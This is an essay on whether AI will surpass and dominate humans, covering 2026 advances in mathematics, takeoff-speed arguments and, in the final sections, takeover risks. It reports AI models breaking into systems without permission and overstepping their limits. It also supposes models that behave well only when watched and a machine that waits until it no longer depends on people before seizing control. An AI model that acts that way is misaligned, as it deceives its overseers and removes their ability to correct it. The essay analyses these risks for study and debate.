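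Ordinary people do better than machines at jobs that involve using things rather than producing text. Machines still have some trouble even with operating a computer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. The company's previous model scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes.

Driving shows how uneven machine ability can be. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, analysed more than 270 million miles of driving and found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. Yet on 11 November 2026 California barred those cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, a signal that a teenager in their first week of driving lessons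 would understand.

Physical work is a debatable test of intelligence, since a person who loses the use of their hands does not become less intelligent. If a robot drops a plate because its fingers are clumsy, the fault may lie in its body. But the Waymo car had the steering and sensors it needed and still misunderstood the situation, which is a failure of intelligence.

Machines have passed ordinary people at mental work, and by a wide margin if we count the number of subjects they can handle. They have not done so in the physical world, where ordinary people can still use common sense to cope with surprises that defeat machines.

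### The best mathematicians

Mathematics allows an unusually fair comparison between machines and leading experts, because a proof is either correct or not, and experts have already tried and failed to solve the famous open problems.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) cites this as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research. Another OpenAI model then solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. It proved that the equations can break down by predicting infinite speeds after a finite time. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, this was only the second time anyone had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million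 reward. Rumours about the proof's origins had circulated among mathematicians, and OpenAI denied all the allegations.

On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 63 per cent of these results are full solutions and another 27 per cent cover special cases. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on roughly one in eleven. The computing for each result cost perhaps $100 to $1,000. Leech and colleagues consider at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which is normal for research at this level.

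One of the October results was a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis is about prime numbers, which thin out irregularly as numbers get larger. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes there are up to any number x. If the hypothesis is true, then for all but small x the estimate is wrong by less than

√x × ln x / (8π)

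For x = 1,000,000 this comes to about 550. The formula gives 78,628 primes and the actual count is 78,498, so the error is 130. The weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, replaces the square root with some power of x between the square root and x itself. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens says he had thought such a result was "complete science fiction". Human experts have since worked through the proof, and one of them called its implications "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

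Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the full hypothesis. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations responsible for Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day. In August, Anthropic had reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, though it made progress on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said then that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

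We now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but nobody can yet explain why in a form that people can follow. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, 2026). Hundreds of mathematicians crowded in to hear the Cambridge mathematician Jack Thorne talk about the proof on 1 December (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026).

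### Whose proofs are they?

A sceptic could say that people deserve much of the credit. Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Epoch AI counts an open problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas clearly came from the machine. It refused to count one solution because the mathematicians had made some of the most important decisions, and one of them thought it "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and machine reasoning.

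This is a good reason not to treat the Riemann proof as a victory of machines over people. It applies less to the October results, because a company that used about three hours of computing on each result, across thousands of problems, cannot have had an expert guiding every one.

The machines' solutions also drew on human work. Roman Sauer, another mathematician who responded to the October results, wrote that he was stunned. He found that two of the solutions used a trick of his, on problems that "could not be farther apart". But human mathematicians borrow tricks all the time, and Sauer had not used this one to solve those two problems. His case fits the cultural view of human success and also shows a machine making better use of inherited knowledge than the person who contributed it.

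Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples, which counts against the suspicion that machines merely search for them. Finding a counterexample can be easier than proving that something always holds.

Machines still have limits in mathematics. On 19 November, the day before Alpöge's announcement, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) carried a report that a race to find high-ranking curves showed the current limits of AI. Mathematicians also choose which questions are worth asking and explain the answers to one another, and there is no good test of whether machines do either better. But machines are now ahead of the best mathematicians at solving problems that people have already stated.

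### The best professionals

Software engineering has changed nearly as much as mathematics. In July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner described how he had supervised Claude as it translated Bun, a tool with about 535,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in 11 days. GitHub, which hosts software projects, rebuilt the program behind its coding assistant in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, and the AI bill was about $120,000. The engineer thought the rebuild would once have taken a team a year or two.

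These projects suit machines particularly well because the old program provides a precise test of the new one. If both give the same outputs for thousands of inputs, the translation is probably good. Architects have no such test for whether a client will like a bathroom design.

The Remote Labor Index includes that less tidy kind of work. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the company Scale AI introduced it in October 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 real projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, including video animation, architecture and data analysis. Clients had paid professionals a total of more than $140,000 for these projects. According to Scale AI, the median project took a person about 11.5 hours and cost $200.

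The AI gets the client's instructions and files and must produce finished work. Human judges then compare this with what the professional delivered, and the AI succeeds if a paying client would find its work at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes three of the projects: a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, a one-minute cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company, and floor plans and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Fable 5, the best model in the summer of 2026, failed all three, though its attempts were better than those of older models. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of the bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

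Scores have risen quickly all the same. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the newest figures:

| When | Best model | Success rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Fable 5.2 therefore still falls short of a professional on 141 projects, nearly three-fifths of the total. But the projects span 23 professions, and no single person works in all of them. An architect who also had to transcribe music, animate cartoons and build web apps would probably fail more than half of the projects too. The score suggests that Fable 5.2 may already be more capable across this work than any one human, though on most projects it does worse than a professional in the relevant field.

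The Center for AI Safety found that the time a project takes a person does not predict whether an AI model can complete it. Models succeeded at projects that took people many hours about as often as at short ones. They can finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at some jobs that a skilled professional does quickly, such as testing a computer game by playing it.

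The index depends on human judges, which is a practical weakness. The center tried an automated judge, adjusted to match human verdicts on older models, but it passed nearly 18 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed only 6 per cent. To notice the false picture of the bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around inside it, and machines that do this kind of work badly are also bad at checking it. For the same reason, success rates based on AI judges may be much too high.

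Benchmarks of this kind also leave out much of what employees do. A freelance project starts with written instructions and ends with a file, while a job lasts for years, and a good employee notices when instructions are wrong, remembers a client's past complaints and asks for help before wasting a week. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

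There is also little evidence that machines can manage a long project alone. One engineer supervised the Bun translation, and Alpöge steered Claude towards the Riemann proof. People supervise models partly as a precaution, because unsupervised models have sometimes overstepped their limits. But the failures in Epoch's office suggest that people also supply some of the judgement.

Machines have passed leading experts in parts of mathematics and in some large, well-defined software jobs. In most of the other professions in the Remote Labor Index, a good human is still better. If progress continues at its 2026 pace, that could change within a year or two.

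### Humanity working together

Machines may already have overtaken everyone in one narrow activity, solving open problems in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked these problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, almost all of them during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Before 2026, the record for one year was four. Thousands of mathematicians had worked on these problems with access to one another's papers, so the comparison is with a whole profession. However, some of the solutions came from people with heavy AI assistance, so those are only partly the work of machines.

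Other kinds of discovery have sped up less, or in ways that are harder to measure. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) that the number of new papers had doubled in some fields within a year, but it could not say how much the extra papers were worth. METR also found that AI was credited with a role in most of the increase in security flaws disclosed in 2026 for two widely used programs, cURL and OpenSSL, but in only a small share of the increase for Firefox and Microsoft's products.

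Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reports that some people wondered whether the Riemann proof was the beginning of superintelligence. The proof does not meet Bostrom's definition, because mathematics is only one domain. Mathematics also suits machines unusually well, because a computer can check the answers.

People together also do many things that no machine has done alone. They mine copper, run hospitals, negotiate treaties, bring up children and make computer chips in factories that depend on thousands of suppliers. If every AI model vanished tomorrow, companies would lose a lot of money and people would go back to working much as they did in 2021. But without people to supply fuel and make repairs, power stations would stop within days or weeks, and the models would stop with them.

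Humanity's ability to run an economy depends partly on physical ability, so it does not prove that humanity is more intelligent than machines. A general who could not walk might still plan a campaign better than his whole army. But running an economy also takes planning, local knowledge and trust among strangers, and nobody has shown that machines could supply these on that scale. By this standard, the singularity has not happened.

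### When will machines be better at everything?

In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked them when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", assuming that nothing disrupted scientific progress. The combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50 per cent date at 2060.

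The answers depended heavily on the wording. AI Impacts asked other respondents when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and the 50 per cent date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the gap suggests that many respondents had no settled opinion. Respondents were also too cautious about mathematics. They expected a machine to need more than a decade to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, but it took about three years.

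Trends in test scores point to much earlier dates. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates that, if progress continues at its recent rate, models will match experts on abstract puzzles by spring 2027 and the very best people by the middle of 2028. On long tasks, they would pass committees of experts by mid-2027. The 95 per cent ranges extend years further. These dates also concern only tests, and a model that beat a committee of experts on every test could still perform poorly in a job.

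Some experts have changed their minds since the autumn's results. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published in the American defence magazine Defense One on 19 November, reported that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. They think so mainly because AI has begun to speed up research, perhaps including research on AI itself. That date is the earliest plausible one, not the most likely, so the forecast differs less from the survey than it appears to. The researchers surveyed in 2023 had already given machines a one in ten chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027.

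## How far beyond humans would machines go, and how suddenly?

Machines could probably go far beyond humans, because nothing known about brains or computers puts a limit near the human level. Nobody knows how suddenly this would happen. That depends mainly on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one easier or harder, and researchers have many arguments about this but few measurements.

The argument from human dominance depends on both how far machines surpass humans and how quickly. Premise 4 is only that machines will exceed humans, and a machine slightly ahead of humanity would not have the advantage over people that people have over gorillas. Speed matters because people respond slowly. If machines took fifty years to pull ahead, governments could write laws, rivals could copy inventions and engineers could correct mistakes, but a month might be too short for a parliament to finish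 debating one bill.

### From one machine to the next

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than humans at designing machines, so it could design one better than itself, which could do the same. This argument skips a step, because a machine might design better machines than humans can and still be unable to design one better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies the missing step in *The Singularity*. If humans designed the first such machine, it is no better than the best machine humans can design. Since it is a better designer than humans, it could design a machine better than that, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor.

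Even with this repair, the argument doesn't show how large each improvement would be or how soon it would come. Each machine might be only slightly better than the last, or take ten years to build. Good also starts from a machine that is already far more intelligent than any person, and does not explain how quickly people would build one.

### Chalmers's three stages

Chalmers divides the process into stages and gives each a name:

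- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

He argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+, unless something prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, but he gave it better than even odds of arriving before 2100.

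Part of his case for the first stage is that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it much faster. After what machines did in 2026, few people would object to this stage.

The second stage depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible. Copying a brain into a computer may not be extendible either, because a more accurate copy would think more like the original person without necessarily being more intelligent. Chalmers argues that programming and machine learning are extendible because engineers can nearly always improve the systems they produce.

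The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, doubts that learning systems are easy to improve, because a system that learns to recognise speech does not become better at learning. The advances of that time came largely from bigger networks and more data, and people had to work hard for any improvement in the algorithms. This is a fair objection to the idea that machines will soon improve themselves. But bigger networks and more data are ways of extending a method, and they helped take AI from recognising speech to proving famous conjectures within about ten years.

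For the third stage, Chalmers relies on his proportionality thesis that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence for this is thin. He compares Alan Turing with an average person and says a fairly small difference in their design ability decided whether the result was a computer or "nothing of importance".

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer, so intelligence and design ability are not the same.

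Chalmers can partly answer the second complaint, because his argument works for any ability, such as programming, that lets a system create others with more of that ability. But an explosion in programming ability would matter to the rest of the world only if other abilities rose with it. Chalmers finds this more plausible for science than for happiness. For dominance, the relevant abilities include strategy, persuasion and inventing useful technology, so a machine that programmed perfectly but didn't understand people would be unlikely to dominate.

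### How the gains add up

Suppose the first machine able to design its own successor has a capability of 100, and the successor is 10 per cent better. Each later percentage gain might be half the one before (10, 5, 2.5), the same as the one before, or a tenth larger (10, 11, 12.1):

| Generations | Gains halve | Gains stay at 10% | Gains grow by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120.6 | 161 | 178 |
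| 10 | 121.3 | 259 | 436 |
| 20 | 121.4 | 673 | 13,436 |

If capability starts at 100 and the gain halves each generation from an initial 10%, capability never reaches 122. Walsh gives a similar example, in which a machine improves itself for ever without exceeding double its original intelligence. But if the gains shrink more slowly, as 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the number of the generation), capability grows without limit, though it takes more than 600 generations to double.

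The time between generations matters too. If each takes a year, intelligence never becomes infinite in any of these sequences. Chalmers supposes instead that the first generation takes two years and each machine works twice as fast as its maker. The following generations then take one year, six months, three months and so on, so all of them fit into four years. If each generation gained 10 per cent, intelligence would pass every finite level by then. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would stop this growth, though perhaps only far above the human level. If the gain halved with each generation, even infinitely many generations would leave the machines at about 121.

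The growth equation for population and output covers these cases as well. Let x be the capability of the machines that do AI research. More capable machines do more research in a year, so let the amount be proportional to x^a. Improvements may also get harder to find, so let the research needed for each further 1 per cent be proportional to x^b. Then

dx/dt = k x^(1 + a − b)

So the earlier p is a − b. Growth runs away if a is larger than b, is exponential if they are equal, and slows down if b is larger. Bostrom uses a similar ratio, dividing the effort that goes into improving a system by how strongly the system resists improvement. In one of Bostrom's models, as Thorstad reports, the first doubling of intelligence takes seven and a half months. Before the end of the eighteenth month the system is a thousand times as intelligent as it was at the start, and at the end of that month the curve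 goes to infinity.

### Do good ideas run out?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easiest fish are caught first, and the rest take longer and longer to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Computer chips doubled in capacity about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as much research as in 1971.

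The chip figures are weaker evidence against a runaway than they seem. There were 21 or 22 doublings in those 43 years, so each took about 14 per cent more research than the last, and b was about 0.2. Suppose the researchers had been programs running on the chips, and doubling the computing power had doubled the research they did, so that a was 1. Each doubling would have taken only 57 per cent as long as the one before. If the first had taken two years, all the rest would have followed within another two years and eight months. This did not happen with human researchers, because their brains did not speed up along with the chips.

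Growth can explode even if ideas get harder to find, as long as the difficulty rises slowly enough. This general result appears in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, which cites the researchers Erdil and Besiroglu.

Thorstad argues, more convincingly, that a may be far below 1. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If doubling the computing power gave only 7 per cent more research, a would be 0.1. With b at 0.2, each doubling would then take longer than the last.

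However, linear gains can be larger than they sound. On the Elo scale for chess players, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 points means a hundred to one, so a steady rise in rating multiplies the odds. Chalmers and Walsh both acknowledge that growth can look explosive on one scale of intelligence and gentle on another. Asking what machines can do, such as how many research problems they solve in a year, is safer than asking how many times more intelligent they are.

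Bottlenecks may slow progress even if there are plenty of ideas. If AI makes a share f of a project s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Even if nine-tenths of the work on a project took no time, the project would be only ten times as fast. Thorstad doubts that anyone could make mining, chip factories and power supply thousands of times more efficient overnight.

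Vinding cites Ramez Naam's example of Intel, which has long used its fastest computers to design faster chips. This feedback loop has not led to runaway improvement. The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because human engineers, who did not get any faster, did much of the work. But Vinding also argues that even a million times as many software researchers would soon run short of chips and energy, and replacing the human engineers with machines would not remove that problem.

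Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, expects machines to put off that problem by writing better algorithms for existing chips. He also observes that most laboratories close at night. If equipment were holding them back, they would run it around the clock, as astronomers do with telescopes. Faster thinking would therefore help most laboratories, but it would make astronomers "twice as frustrated".

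The evidence supports Thorstad's claim that nobody has shown growth would continue through many rounds of improvement. But he is disputing the prediction that machines will become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people, and a much smaller lead might be dangerous. He concedes that diminishing returns may not greatly hinder research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". If machines quickly reached ten times human ability and then stopped improving, they would fall short of the predicted explosion, but people might still be unable to catch up.

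### Is the human level special?

Walsh also objects to treating human intelligence as a tipping point. Copernicus showed that the universe does not revolve around the Earth, and Darwin showed that people are little different from apes. Walsh likewise sees no reason why human intelligence should be a special point on the scale from cockroach to human, but allows that there may be a tipping point somewhere else.

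The human level of ability has no special status in nature, but it matters because humans do AI research. A machine less able than a good researcher can only assist human researchers. Once it is as good, a company can run thousands of copies, whereas each new human researcher takes twenty-five years to raise and educate. The important level is therefore that of a competent AI researcher, which a machine might reach while still worse than a child at manual tasks such as tying shoelaces. Chalmers notes that self-improvement could in principle start even lower, with a system good at improving itself and little else.

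Walsh thought this sort of argument assumes its conclusion, because people might not be clever enough to build a machine that can start the process. He still expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years, but thought we would have to "program much of this painfully ourselves".

The other limits Walsh describes are less of an obstacle. Neither machines nor people can send signals faster than light or solve mathematically unsolvable problems. A machine that cannot find the perfect route for a thousand delivery vans may still find a much better one than a human dispatcher. Walsh sees little reason to assume that the limits of intelligence lie far above us, but Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to them. Yudkowsky gives a physical reason to agree with Chalmers. Nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and he calculates that a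 mind running a million times as fast as a human one would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Speed alone does not produce insight, as Vinge's example of a fast-thinking dog illustrates, but a human engineer who thought that fast would be far more useful than the dog.

### An explosion from inside and outside

An intelligence explosion might be hard to recognise while it was happening. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) imagines a society of minds that exist as software. If engineers doubled the computer's speed, everything inside it would speed up together, including clocks and conversations. The inhabitants would notice only that the outside world seemed slower.

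People outside would see the minds speed up. For a while they could record events and play them back slowly, but they would fall further behind and eventually be unable to record enough. Even a complete record might not help, because an efficient society would compress its information to save memory, and perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random noise. Hutter concludes that outsiders might measure some coarse statistics of the machine without being able to connect them with intelligence.

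He distinguishes two directions of growth. In an inward explosion, the minds turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, which outsiders could watch from a safe distance. In an outward explosion, they turn more and more matter into computers, so outsiders must compete with them for resources and eventually have nowhere to flee. Computing currently grows in both directions, because companies build more and faster computers.

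Hutter's outsiders could still judge the society by its effects. New medicines would cure patients whether or not doctors could follow the research. On a small scale, mathematicians already accept the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem, which has too many cases for a person to practically check by hand.

### The gap between chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky argues that machines could improve suddenly by pointing to human evolution, the best-known case in which a fairly small change in minds had enormous effects. He puts the human brain at about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He thinks better design accounts for most of the difference in ability, because evolution could have enlarged a brain much faster than it did. Whether or not he is right about design, humans reached the Moon without brains a hundred times the size of an ape's, which counts against the idea that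 every step up in intelligence needs a vast increase in computing power.

He also argues that the benefits of intelligence did not fall away sharply as human brains evolved. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same work with slightly less. If more thinking had brought no benefit, brains would have shrunk to save energy, much as someone whose room is already bright enough uses less electricity when light bulbs become more efficient. Instead brains grew, so the extra thinking must have been worth the energy it used.

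That reasoning covers the benefits only up to the human level, and it measures them in surviving children, not in technology. Yudkowsky acknowledges that brains have probably not been under strong pressure to grow recently, since Neanderthals may have had larger ones than ours. His case for an explosion therefore needs a further step. Natural selection improved brains from outside, at a fairly steady pace, whereas a machine that redesigned itself would get better at redesigning. He thinks that if steady outside pressure was enough to produce humans, a process that also speeds itself up should go much further.

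The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, expects a more gradual change, because somebody will probably build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI first, and that version will already transform the world. He still expects very fast growth, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, roughly five times the average since 2000.

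*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes his answer to the chimpanzee argument. Natural selection did not favour chimpanzees for using technology or accumulating culture, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for millions of years. When conditions changed and selection began to favour those skills, they improved rapidly. But AI developers want useful systems from the beginning, so they should find such easy improvements along the way.

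Yudkowsky and Christiano returned to this answer in *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021). Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's "tech" but less than 10 per cent of the human effect on the world. Brains that evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people could also build nuclear power stations. He concluded that some small changes in design must improve ability in many fields at once, whatever selection favoured, and that AI developers might stumble on one. He accused Christiano of assuming smooth progress by default just because engineering differs from evolution.

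Developers can also miss easy gains. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives the example of neural networks, which the field dismissed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early kind in their book *Perceptrons*. Developers also train systems on what they can measure, which may not be what they most want. Christiano is probably right that companies leave fewer easy gains unused than natural selection did, but they may still leave some.

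Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, attributes the human advantage to accumulated culture. He therefore thinks the gap between humans and chimpanzees is weak evidence of what a better brain could do by itself. But culture can still turn a small improvement in learning into a sudden rise in ability. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill survives for about ten copies on average. At 95 per cent it survives for about twenty, which doubles the time others have to build on it.

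Machines that learn from human writing have already benefited from shared knowledge, so they may not get the same gain again. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have only just crossed the threshold for sharing knowledge. People can talk, but they can't copy a complete skill from one mind to another, as programs can. He admits that the first small amount of sharing might have brought most of the benefit, but he doubts that so young a species has already crossed every important threshold.

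Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison with evolution altogether. The argument he criticises treats AI training like evolution, as a slow process that builds a fast learner, which then outpaces it. One difference is that before culture, most of what an animal learned died with it, so genes carried nearly all lasting progress. Progress became much faster when people began to pass on what they had learned. AI developers already save what each model has learned, so there may be no similar speed-up to come.

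The human case therefore shows that a modest change in minds can have an enormous effect, but not how likely this is in AI. Mathematics in 2026 gave some support to both sides. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index had been rising fairly steadily, which supported Christiano's view, yet the number of famous open problems solved suddenly jumped, which supported Yudkowsky's. Gradual progress can still surprise people when it makes machines able to do an important task for the first time.

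### AI in AI research

AI already helps to improve AI, though it is hard to say how much. Google DeepMind reported one small, well-defined case in 2025. Its system AlphaEvolve, which uses the company's Gemini models to write and test programs, found a faster way to do a calculation needed for training Gemini, and this cut the training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve thus sped up the production of models like the ones it ran on, but halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of that size.

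The same year, METR tested whether AI made experienced programmers faster. Sixteen developers did 246 real tasks on software they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to the models of late 2026, but it is still a good reason to distrust researchers' impressions of how much AI helps them.

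Faster programming speeds up only part of AI research. If programming takes 40 per cent of a project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project becomes about 1.6 times as fast. Researchers spend the rest of the time choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. For a much larger speedup, AI would have to take over those parts too, or reduce the number of experiments that researchers need.

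Companies have spent more on chips and staff as AI models have improved, so the improvement does not prove that a runaway loop has begun. A good test would be whether progress sped up while the number of researchers and computing power stayed the same. Without such a measurement, it is hard to tell whether the experts in Croxton's report, who think superintelligence may come soon, have seen the start of an intelligence explosion or the effects of unusually large budgets.

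### Limits on the speed

Chalmers thought that if anything stopped an explosion, it would most likely be a lack of motivation. People might decide not to build more intelligent machines, or the machines might decide that creating successors was against their interests. He was not confident that people would hold back. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might try to stop such machines from being built, they generally thought it would not, because a foreign power might then build them first. Hutter also considered unwillingness the most likely obstacle to a singularity, but he did not think it very likely to prevent one.

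In December 2026 Altman called for governments to deliberately slow recursive self-improvement. Sanders reports that he said there would have to be limits on "how fast and how far that is allowed to go". He thought such limits were more important than a rule giving everyone access to new models before companies use them for automated research. Altman, who called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist", said he had found this conclusion hard to accept.

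Such limits would be difficult to write. A cap on how much better each new model may be would achieve little if companies could release new models twice as often. A cap on computing power would be easier to check, but it would not stop machines from finding better algorithms for the chips they already had. The rules would also have to cover unreleased models, because a company can use a model for research without selling it.

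## Would more intelligent machines take control?

Intelligence alone would not make machines seek control. They might still take it as a means to some other goal, or people might hand it to them one decision at a time. Nobody has seen a machine try to take over a society, but in 2026 several AI models broke into computer systems without permission.

Premise 5 is that machines would use their advantage in ways that humans do not want and cannot stop. The fate of gorillas is a poor guide to whether they would, because machines differ from a rival species in ways that could make them either safer or more dangerous.

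### How machines differ from a rival species

People decide how to train a machine, and they can discard any version that behaves badly. But engineers do not write a modern AI model's goals into it. They reward some outputs and discourage others, and training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it does well. This may produce a model that always behaves well, or one that behaves well only when it is observed. Similarly, a shepherd who keeps only the puppies that leave his sheep alone may end up with dogs that never chase sheep, or with dogs that chase them only when he is away.

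Copying also has advantages for both people and machines. Developers can put one program through thousands of invented situations before they trust it with a real one, which no employer can do with a new employee. But every copy has the same faults. If a model misbehaves in one task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem. Once its copies are doing a million tasks a day, they will misbehave about 100 times a day. If the copies all have the same goal for the world, they might also cooperate against people more easily than strangers would.

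The speed of machines mostly makes them harder for people to control. A program that does a day's work in a minute leaves its supervisor little time to object. People can set other programs to watch it, but then they have to trust those programs. Speed matters less for physical work because some steps, such as waiting for concrete to set, take a machine as long as a person.

Machines share no ancestors with humans, and they do not need meat, farmland or mates. Animals with similar needs are often each other's worst competitors, so these differences should reduce conflict. Some conflict will remain, because computers need electricity and land. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 77 per cent of Americans worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. For now, that conflict is between people and companies.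 The lack of kinship could also hurt people, because many of us want to protect gorillas for their resemblance to humans, and a machine might have no such sympathy for us. However, language models learn from human writing, which contains a great deal about both kindness and conquest.

Finally, machines depend on people for power, chips and repairs. The comparison with gorillas leaves this out, because early humans never needed gorillas for anything. This dependence is probably the best protection people have at present. It will weaken if robots learn to run power stations and chip factories, and a machine could wait until then to take control.

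### The case that intelligence brings no wish to rule

In a passage reprinted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, Pinker attributes the fear of a machine takeover to "the fallacy that intelligence implies a will to power". Humans happen to have both, but a mind could have one without the other. Chess programs, for example, play better than any person but have no desire for power.

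Yann LeCun argues that evolution gave some people a drive to dominate because humans are a social species with a hierarchy. Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have similar drives, though they are less intelligent than humans. Orangutans are clever but mostly solitary, and he says they lack the drive. LeCun adds that most clever staff who work for less clever leaders do not want the leader's job. He expects people to design machines like these staff, so that humans will keep setting the agenda.

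LeCun is probably right that a machine would not have an ape's interest in rank unless its training produced one. But people cleared the gorillas' forests for timber and farmland, not for rank, which social animals compete for within their own group. A machine with no desire to dominate could harm people in the same way, by wanting something they were using.

The comparison with staff is more reassuring, but it leaves out why clever employees obey. They earn a salary, they would go to prison for stealing the company, and few of them could run it alone. Even so, staff sometimes take over. The mayors of the palace were officials who governed the Frankish kingdom on behalf of its kings. In 751 one of them, Pippin, sent the last of these kings to a monastery and took the throne.

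Pinker defended his position again in the autumn of 2026, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), after Alexander, a blogger, challenged him to a public debate. He stands by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". Like Kelly, he objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity, and he adds that any system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

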